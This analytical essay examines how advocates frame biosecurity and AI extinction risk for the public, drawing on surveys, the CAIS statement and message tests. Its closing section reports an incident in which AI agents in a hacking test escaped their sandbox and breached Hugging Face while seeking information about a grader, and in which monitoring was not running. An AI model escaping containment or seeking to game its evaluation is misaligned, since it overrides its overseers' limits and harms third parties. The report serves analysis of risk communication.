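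For someone who isn't a longtermist, though, extinction may be the weaker part of the argument. A 0.1% chance of extinction comes to 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, about half of Nanda's figure for deaths from COVID-19. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is also a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. That adds 16 million expected deaths, twice as many as extinction does. A speaker who cares mainly about people alive today can therefore discuss only catastrophes short of extinction and keep most of the case. A longtermist who did the same would leave out the main reason for their concern.

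### Three ways of putting it

The case for reducing biotechnology risk is easiest to accept when phrased as "prevent the next pandemic". Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommended saying "pandemic" instead of the specialists' term, "global catastrophic biological risk", which one interviewee feared would make listeners roll their eyes. They also advised speakers to avoid the most extreme scenarios, offer solutions, and point out that the same spending helps against ordinary diseases. This last point matters most in poorer countries, where, according to one interviewee, people care that their children are dying of malaria and tuberculosis now.

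Unfortunately, most people take "the next pandemic" to mean another COVID-19. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries about AI. Respondents rated "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" as less of a problem today than any other listed issue except AI itself, according to the EA Forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. The post suggests that the phrase covers both new engineered threats and help with the next COVID-19, which are very different, and that the public probably has the second in mind.

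Officials have reason to focus on pandemics that resemble past ones. When the UK Health Security Agency published its first overall ranking of health threats in June 2026, it put respiratory pandemics at the top partly because of their "repeated historical precedence", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR* (2026). An engineered pandemic has no such precedent. A minister who accepts the comparison with COVID-19 may therefore spend the money on influenza, which is worthwhile but not what the speaker asked for.

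Many of the experts Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed thought preparing for ordinary outbreaks would build the capacity to handle far worse ones. A minority disagreed. One contrasted preparing for a rainy day in Florida with preparing for a major hurricane, and another warned that if advocates made catastrophic risks sound routine, nobody would fund work on them or take them seriously.

"Prevent engineered pandemics" is closer to Nanda's worry, but it brings up disputes about laboratory research and the origin of COVID-19. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) mentions continuing disagreement over whether pandemics have natural, accidental or intentional origins, and lists a May 2025 White House order on the safety of biological research among the American policies in this area. A listener who believes that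 COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory may agree at once and assume the speaker shares that view. One who believes it came from animals may suspect the speaker of promoting a conspiracy theory, and a virologist may think the speaker is accusing the whole profession.

Nanda tried to avoid the dispute over a laboratory leak by saying that a pandemic could plausibly start that way, whether or not COVID-19 did. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* warns of "accidental misuse" and "hostile actors" without blaming anybody for the last pandemic.

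The word "engineered" also appeals to people who think more about security than health. One expert interviewed by Schoch-Spana and colleagues credited the national security community with a "tolerance for thinking about worst-case catastrophes". A politician who has little interest in international public health may still want protection from an attack. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* contrasts President Trump's withdrawal from the World Health Organization with his concern about engineered viruses.

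There is little recent polling on deliberate biological attacks, and much of it comes from organisations with an interest in the results. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports a poll by the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America in which 9% of Americans thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological threat, 44% somewhat prepared, and about a third not prepared at all. Emergent BioSolutions (2025), which sells biodefence products, found that 65% of about 250 American policy opinion leaders thought a biological attack on the United States was becoming more likely. These figures suggest that the idea of an attack is not strange to Americans, but they are little evidence of how Americans see the idea of an engineered worldwide pandemic.

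"Prevent extinction" is the most exact wording for a longtermist, but it is the hardest to believe because the comparison with COVID-19 doesn't help show that a pandemic could cause extinction. It is also not the most accurate description of Nanda's concern, since he thought the collapse of civilisation would be bad enough. Most speakers with a few minutes to talk would probably do best to say "engineered pandemics" and add that the danger does not depend on where COVID-19 came from.

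### Information that could help an attacker

A sceptical listener will ask how anyone could cause such a pandemic. A specific answer would be more persuasive, but it might also help someone cause one. Specialists call this an information hazard, which Atanda and colleagues, following Bostrom, define as a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An AI researcher can often answer doubts by publishing an experiment in which a system misbehaved, but a biosecurity researcher may have to withhold the most convincing evidence, so the listener has to take the claim partly on trust.

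Atanda and colleagues at RAND propose a procedure for deciding what research to publish. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on separate five-point scales, and the two scores place the research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. Higher-risk work may continue while its authors withhold methods or data, and in rare cases it stops altogether. The procedure is meant for research findings, so it is less useful to someone preparing a talk for newcomers. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), in a version adapted for an introductory course, is written for people in that position. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that they sometimes feel fear and uncertainty about the subject themselves.

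Experts disagree about how much the public should hear. In *Anonymous answers*, a series by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 11 biosecurity specialists explained how they handle such information. The most cautious worried about drawing any attention to biological weapons, pointing out that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets. This expert said that biosecurity should recruit more specialists but never become a popular movement. On that view, even Nanda's outline is risky if enough people hear it.

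Others thought secrecy did more harm. One said it had been surprisingly hard, as a newcomer to the field, to learn what problem everyone was trying to solve, and that withholding the reasons for concern led to scepticism and even ridicule. Another wanted to publicise weaknesses that only governments could fix, since officials can't act on a danger they have never heard of. A third complained that a few people had used worries about information hazards to gain a lot of influence, and that outsiders could not check their reasoning.

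The specialists also disagreed about which stories are dangerous. One argued that exciting stories about a lone attacker who kills a billion people from a garage are more likely to inspire someone than an honest account of the years of work, the expense and the likelihood of getting caught. The Belfer Center's story of a determined amateur is a mild version. If this specialist is right, the most frightening version is less accurate and more dangerous than a sober one.

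A speaker can still describe vividly what a pandemic would do to people's lives. One of the experts interviewed by Schoch-Spana and colleagues suggested describing empty supermarket shelves, people afraid to shake hands, and workers staying at home for fear of infection. About three years after that interview, people around the world saw all of this. Such a description includes nothing about methods, and Nanda's argument needs only the claim that engineered diseases could be worse than natural ones. This approach will not satisfy the expert who worried about attention itself, but it avoids the more obvious danger of giving instructions.

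### AI-assisted weapons as a bridge

Some listeners who cannot imagine an AI system with its own goals can easily imagine a terrorist with a capable AI assistant. A speaker can tell them that AI might help more people make biological weapons, which connects an unfamiliar danger to one they already understand.

Polls suggest that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which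 nearly nine in ten Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years. None of these results is specifically about biological weapons.

When people do connect AI with pandemics, they seem to expect it to help. Respondents to the Seismic survey thought that AI would do more good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention than in any other area. That expectation is reasonable if they were thinking of vaccines and early warning, but a speaker who brings up AI-assisted weapons is contradicting it.

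Someone who fears that terrorists will use chatbots will support checks on who can use a powerful AI system and what it will help them do, but can still think an AI takeover absurd. Those checks would not stop a system that nobody controlled. The message also carries a biological risk, because public warnings that AI could help an attacker reach people who might want to try it.

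## Comparing AI with familiar dangers and citing experts

Speakers can introduce the risk from biotechnology with COVID-19, which almost every listener remembers. AI has not yet caused a disaster that everyone remembers, so speakers compare it with a danger or upheaval that listeners already take seriously, or name respected people who are worried about it.

### Apes and computers

Nanda's comparison with gorillas, whose survival depends on what people want, leaves out that people design, train and test AI systems. A listener can reasonably think this gives us an advantage gorillas never had. Gorillas also still exist, so their situation is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. A speaker who wants to argue that AI could cause extinction has to explain why AI systems would be less tolerant of us than we are of gorillas.

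Even a simple comparison can sound odd. In August 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young published ten short arguments for existential risk from AI through AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Grace leads. In one, an orangutan "uses a stick to control juice" while humans control the orangutan. Grace and Young then asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

A writer on the EA Forum called this one of the strangest passages they had ever read. They objected that hardly anyone speaks of controlling juice, and that it is unclear why it matters that an orangutan can use a tool. Their own version used chimpanzees, which are more closely related to us than orangutans are. Chimps are stronger and more agile than we are, but we can destroy their habitats or put them in zoos because we are more intelligent. The writer ended by asking whether chimps are better off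 because a more intelligent species exists.

The critic thought that people often shorten an argument without deciding which ideas the listener needs. A friend's poster for PauseAI showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing it, and a general AI building a chess program and using that. The critic's partner took it to mean that a general AI is an AI that makes chess AIs. To avoid such misunderstandings, the critic imagines asking listeners to explain the idea back.

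The chimpanzee version is easier to read, but the critic relied on instinct and did not test it. The orangutan passage scored about average in a test, so its wording may matter less than the critic thought. The rewrite also drops the question of whether orangutans should have invented humans, which is peculiar but useful because it reminds the reader that people are choosing to build AI. The comparison with apes otherwise leaves this out.

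A speaker can avoid mentioning apes or doom by saying that AI is a big deal, on the scale of computers or the Industrial Revolution. Many specialists would agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This claim would also be new to some listeners. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the public expected less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of forecasts.

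Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution prepares people for changes to work, war and government that nobody can predict in detail. But humanity came through the Industrial Revolution richer and far more numerous, and steam engines had no goals of their own, so a listener may conclude that AI will bring some hard decades followed by a better life, and that retraining workers is the sensible response. Someone who agrees that AI is a big deal has a reason to keep listening, but has not yet accepted any probability of extinction.

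### Nuclear war and the statement of May 2023

Nuclear war is closer to what worried researchers have in mind. It is a man-made danger that could kill on an enormous scale but has not yet done so. Governments work to prevent it without proof that it will happen, and people don't think diplomats are strange for doing this work.

AI and nuclear weapons differ in ways that matter for policy. Warheads don't choose their targets, and governments own all of them. Private companies build the most capable AI systems and sell them to the public, who find them useful, and some people hope AI will cure cancer. Most people also know how a nuclear weapon kills. But it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity, said Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*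 (2026).

Some listeners will take the comparison literally and imagine an AI that launches missiles. Researchers at RAND concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have safeguards, though this could change if armed forces gave AI a role in the decision. A listener who thinks missile launches are the whole danger may find this reassuring.

The best-known use of the comparison is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories.

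The sentence gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. It does not explain how AI would kill everyone, so the signatories did not have to argue about mechanisms. It also proposes no policy, which meant a company chief could sign it and go on building AI alongside a campaigner demanding that he stop. Each omission made the sentence easier to agree with but less informative about what the signatories believed.

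The sentence persuades mainly by naming two other risks, which places extinction from AI among problems that already have government departments and treaties. "Alongside" is usefully vague, since it could mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. However, the sentence still includes the word "extinction", so it did not win agreement by omitting the claim that people find hardest to believe.

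Readers on the EA Forum argued about the statement's omission of climate change. One thought this was probably its biggest problem, because it made the authors seem to be ignoring the most obvious danger and made the sentence sound right-wing. Another guessed that mentioning climate change would annoy both people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would feel it was being belittled. The second reader added that everyone was mostly guessing and that a cheap experiment could settle the matter.

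The evidence is better on how the public received the sentence as published. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The group then put the statement to a new sample, of whom 31.2% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of those who disagreed into themes, and one answer could contain several.

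| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other problems should take priority, and many people who raised it mentioned pandemics or nuclear war. Comparing AI with these dangers makes it sound serious, but can also lead listeners to rank the three. Some put AI last, though they may still support doing something about it. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of respondents younger than the median age said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older respondents. Respondents also often mentioned climate change.

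Hardly any respondents called the idea science fiction, which is surprising if strangeness is the main obstacle. But people may not know or say why they reject a claim, and a respondent who finds extinction absurd could just write that AI will not cause it. Rethink Priorities warned that the explanations might be rationalisations. It also did not test a version without the comparison to nuclear war, so nobody knows whether the comparison gained more agreement than it lost.

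### Surveys of AI researchers

The statement's signatories chose to sign, so their signatures don't show how common their worry is. Surveys are an attempt to find out. Grace has led four rounds of a survey of researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest round. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

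Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so a few answers of 90% can raise the mean without changing the median. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

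These figures are higher than earlier ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question in the 2023 survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022 for a slightly different question, about "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcomes. Other researchers got 2% with a similar question.

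The rise in the median from 5% to 10% is easy to overstate, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few of them change their answers. If two in every hundred respondents in 2024 had answered slightly lower, fewer than half would have given 10% or more.

Critics objected to the wording of the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, said that many questions took the point of view of an "AI-doomer". Some asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. The extinction question quoted above does not, but asking it may suggest that extinction is a serious possibility. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University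 of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. The Center for AI Safety's statement does not explain this either.

Wording changes some of the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. The extinction answers seem steadier. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. But all three versions mentioned extinction, so comparing them could not show whether mentioning it raises the answers.

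The other main criticism is that researchers who are not worried about AI might never open the survey. A reader raised this objection about the previous round when Grace (2024) summarised it in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about a tenth of them.

Grace answered this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 data. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have based their decision to reply on their views about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The most useful check was the median among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. It was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced the result on their own. The response rate was 15%, and Grace cites research suggesting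 that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to so many people.

These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers dominated the survey, but they don't show what the majority who didn't respond think. Worried researchers could even be underrepresented. Portfolio reports that the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts got its names.

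A speaker can avoid the problem by claiming only that about 760 published AI researchers (51% of 1,489) put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. That is true even if nobody who ignored the invitation agreed with them. It refutes the idea that nobody who understands AI is worried, which Grace gives as one of her two reasons for doing the survey, but it doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe.

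The 760 could also be wrong. A sceptic on the EA Forum would trust a doctor more than an eight-year-old to read a brain scan, but not to predict an apocalypse. Doctors learn to read scans by repeatedly finding out whether they were right, and AI researchers can't practise predicting extinction that way. They do know more than most people about how well anyone understands and controls current systems, which is relevant to several steps of the argument. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates and would rather they led to closer study than to action based on the exact numbers.

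Other surveys ask different questions, and a careless speaker can make them sound alike. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, which is about one in 8,000 people now alive. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Somebody can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about disinformation, which they see every day.

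Smaller surveys from late 2026 found similar disagreement. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, said 60–80%, that others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and that a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. A speaker who quotes only the professors is selecting experts who support the claim.

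### The "From Inside" interviews

Many listeners would rather hear from a person than be given a survey figure. Palisade Research's "From Inside" presents the worry through interviews with current and former AI company staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Asked why he stays at Google DeepMind, Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

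Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative for two reasons that matter to anyone who quotes the series. SMARTmania reports that most people who agreed to take part had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Someone who joined a safety team because they feared extinction probably still fears it. The interviews are good evidence that some people with inside knowledge are frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

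Insiders' estimates are also hard to combine. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Irving set no time limit on his 50%. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It would be meaningless to average the three or to say that insiders put the risk at "10 to 70%".

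### When the listener distrusts the expert

Citing an authority means that listeners don't have to evaluate the argument themselves. A minister with ten minutes to spare cannot work out whether AI systems will seek power, but she can understand that hundreds of researchers think the danger is serious. Most people rely on experts in much the same way for their beliefs about vaccines and bridges.

Belief that rests on expert opinion lasts only until someone with similar credentials disagrees. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told CityNews that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". A listener who accepted the danger because experts fear it has no way to choose between him and Irving, but one who has followed the argument can at least ask which step Guerrero-Saade rejects.

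Some listeners distrust experts. Conservatives in one set of focus groups discounted what company chiefs said. In one test of short arguments for AI risk, the appeal to expert opinion did worst. People who work for AI companies know the systems best, but they also have money at stake, so some critics dismiss their warnings as marketing. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told her interviewer that people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Academics and former employees avoid that objection, but listeners can still suspect them of wanting attention or research funding.

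In the 2024 survey, 72% of the researchers wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years: 34% preferred a faster pace than now, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. A speaker can therefore cite the survey to support more safety research, but has to argue for a slowdown without the researchers' authority, even to listeners who trust them.

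## Starting with harms people already see

An appeal to experts works only on listeners who trust them. A speaker who begins with something people already worry about, such as losing a job to software or a child confiding in a chatbot, relies less on that trust. Trippenbach and colleagues argued for this approach in detail in November 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to demand action on AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They think AI could cause human extinction and want governments to reduce the risk, but they advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children, mental health and relationships.

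Nanda hoped some listeners would change careers, so he needed them to believe in the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues want many voters to sign petitions and contact politicians, which people can do without having any opinion about extinction.

### Why begin with jobs and children

The argument starts from salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others. Most people tell pollsters they favour strong rules for AI, but politicians can ignore opinions that don't affect votes. When the public cares little about an issue, officials and lobbyists mostly decide it. Trippenbach and colleagues expect them to choose faster development, especially in the United States, where opponents of AI regulation have set up political funds to help elect like-minded legislators.

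In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. According to the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), 52% of parents would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one.

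Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that most people see AI as one of many things that make life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Campaigners can therefore skip the difficult job of making people care about AI and show them how it affects things they already care about.

A follow-up in Sweden, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), found the same pattern. The 2,013 people surveyed in March 2026 expected AI to make almost every social problem worse over the next five years. They were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, and healthcare was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help. Women were more pessimistic than men on nearly every issue except unemployment, where the share expecting AI to make things worse exceeded the share expecting it to make things better by about 30 percentage points for both sexes. This gives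 campaigners who want men and women to respond alike a good reason to choose jobs.

AI may no longer rank so low. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). The Seismic survey asked about problems today and covered fewer countries, so we can't tell from the two polls how much opinion changed in a year. But if people now worry about AI itself, campaigners have less need to attach it to other issues.

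Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but even then they were rare. An international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November barely changed their number. In August 2025 newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, as did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero.

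This is suggestive, but the authors admit that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting engagement. They also note that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no mass movement. But people also heard about AI and jobs throughout those years, and AI still ranked low in the Seismic survey. The lack of a movement therefore counts against the message they recommend as much as against the one they reject.

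### Three claims about psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues use three findings from psychology to explain why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it concerns themselves.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which the psychologist Jeff Greenberg and others developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and cling harder to their existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. They suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to hear such a message and act on it, and so overestimate its effect on everyone else.

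The idea that reminders of death put people off fits badly with the rest of their evidence. Their main example of a story that engaged the public is a teenager's suicide, which they say is easy for a parent to imagine. If the idea were right, that story should have put people off too. In their message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction did better than warnings about inequality, which need not mention death. Clinging to a worldview also doesn't always mean rejecting a warning. Someone who already distrusts technology companies might cling to that distrust and believe the warning more readily.

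There is firmer evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose something doubles every four months. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every four months will predict a tenfold increase over three years, but the true increase is 512-fold. Trippenbach and colleagues say this bias affects even highly educated people who know about it. They think it makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, particularly those in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

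But the bias mostly explains why people think the danger is far away, and it would also make them expect AI to take their jobs later than it will. A speaker can get around it by saying when researchers expect something to happen, without asking people to imagine exponential growth. People may also doubt that progress will stay exponential because they have reasons to expect it to slow down, rather than because of a bias.

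The third claim relies on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself. Most people have had a job or been a teenager, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so warnings of one don't connect to anyone's own experience. This claim supports the conclusion better than the other two do, since it at least explains why messages about jobs and children should do well. But the effect is about memory, and people can remember a message without believing it or acting on it.

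People also seem to worry more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning and psychology, found this among its participants. Asked about their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% one of the two highest. One of the groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise, whom they call World Guardians, shows the same tendency. Its members feel fairly safe in their own jobs but are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

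The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these effects operates on messages about AI. It also discusses a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion about nuclear war even though no viewer had lived through one. The paper replies that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is right, people can take an unprecedented disaster seriously once they have seen a smaller version of it. A real incident involving AI might then lead people to take extinction seriously, as Hiroshima did with nuclear war.

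### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

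| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often least compelling than most | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often least compelling than most | People aged 35 to 44 |
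| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. The paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics", but respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six themes. This exception matters to anyone who speaks at universities, where much AI safety recruitment takes place.

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Fifteen questions with four messages each give 60 places to fill, so each respondent saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is:

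score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message scores 1 if everyone always picks it as most compelling, −1 if everyone always picks it as least compelling, and 0 if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often. Researchers like the method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give many of them high marks, which makes the messages hard to tell apart. Choosing the best and worst of four is also much easier than ranking 18.

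The drawback is that the scores are only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 messages together have as many wins as losses. The six themes would be ranked from first to last whether all of them were persuasive or none were. If the jobs messages would get 5% of people to sign a petition, for example, the order of the themes could be the same whether the extinction messages would get 4% to sign or nobody, but a campaigner would want to know which.

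The gap between concern about jobs and concern about extinction may also come partly from making people choose between them. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly the same as the 57% in the Seismic survey who were concerned about jobs. Losing control is not the same as extinction, and it is easy to tell a pollster that one is concerned. But these figures suggest that many people who put extinction last in a forced choice would not reject it if a speaker raised it alone.

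MaxDiff also can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind, because respondents may pick the jobs messages simply because they already agree with them. To measure a change of belief, researchers have to compare randomly chosen groups or ask the same people before and after, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. In a pilot study described by Wilson on the EA Forum, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The study was small, but it suggests that explaining a subject can affect people even if they rank it last.

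The MaxDiff test also recorded people's guesses about what would move them to act, not whether they signed a petition or contacted a representative. Focus groups from the same research programme give a reason to doubt the guesses about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who takes a warning about AI seriously may therefore sign up for a course rather than support the campaign. Messages about children may be more useful, because parents of any party can want the government to protect their children.

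Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one also matters a great deal. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left a user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the choice of theme mattered more than the tactic used to present it, but they tried only three versions of the extinction warning, and a better version might have scored higher.

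### From present problems to future ones

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to find a script that begins with jobs and goes on to extinction. Engagious, an American research consultancy, held focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment.

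The script that Engagious recommends starts with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy, and the feeling that AI is dehumanising. It then describes a recent incident as an emerging problem. Next come the future dangers, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and ending with AI that threatens humanity by itself. The script closes with six policies:

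- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- Companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must be able to switch their AI off in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the July round, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe, and it included no recent incident. Liberals found this reason fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then rewrote the script as details of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face were coming out.

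In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to MINT's research newsletter *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part, and outside investigators concluded that the agents were looking for information about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Security staff would have been alerted more than a day before the breach if the monitoring software had been running.

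Engagious replaced the warnings from company chiefs with this story and saw a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them. Engagious had expected that talking about current problems would give it enough credibility to introduce the risk of catastrophe, without needing a real example in between.

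Trippenbach and colleagues would probably have predicted this, since the story gave listeners the reference point that extinction lacks. Films also helped participants in August make sense of a real event, although PauseAI blames films for making people laugh at the risk. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, possibly because the new script included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood.

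The comparison between the rounds is weak evidence about the effect of the story itself. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. Besides adding the story and the remarks about science fiction, it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe about themselves, with the one about dehumanisation, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive. A better test would randomly assign listeners to hear the same script with or without the story.

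The incident makes it easier to believe two steps of the argument for extinction, that AI systems may do harmful things nobody asked for and that the companies that build them may fail to notice in time. It doesn't make the other steps easier to believe. According to the investigators, the agents were after information about a test, which is far short of taking over the world or killing everyone. A listener might also draw too narrow a lesson and ask only for better computer security, as people do when they take "the next pandemic" to mean another COVID-19.

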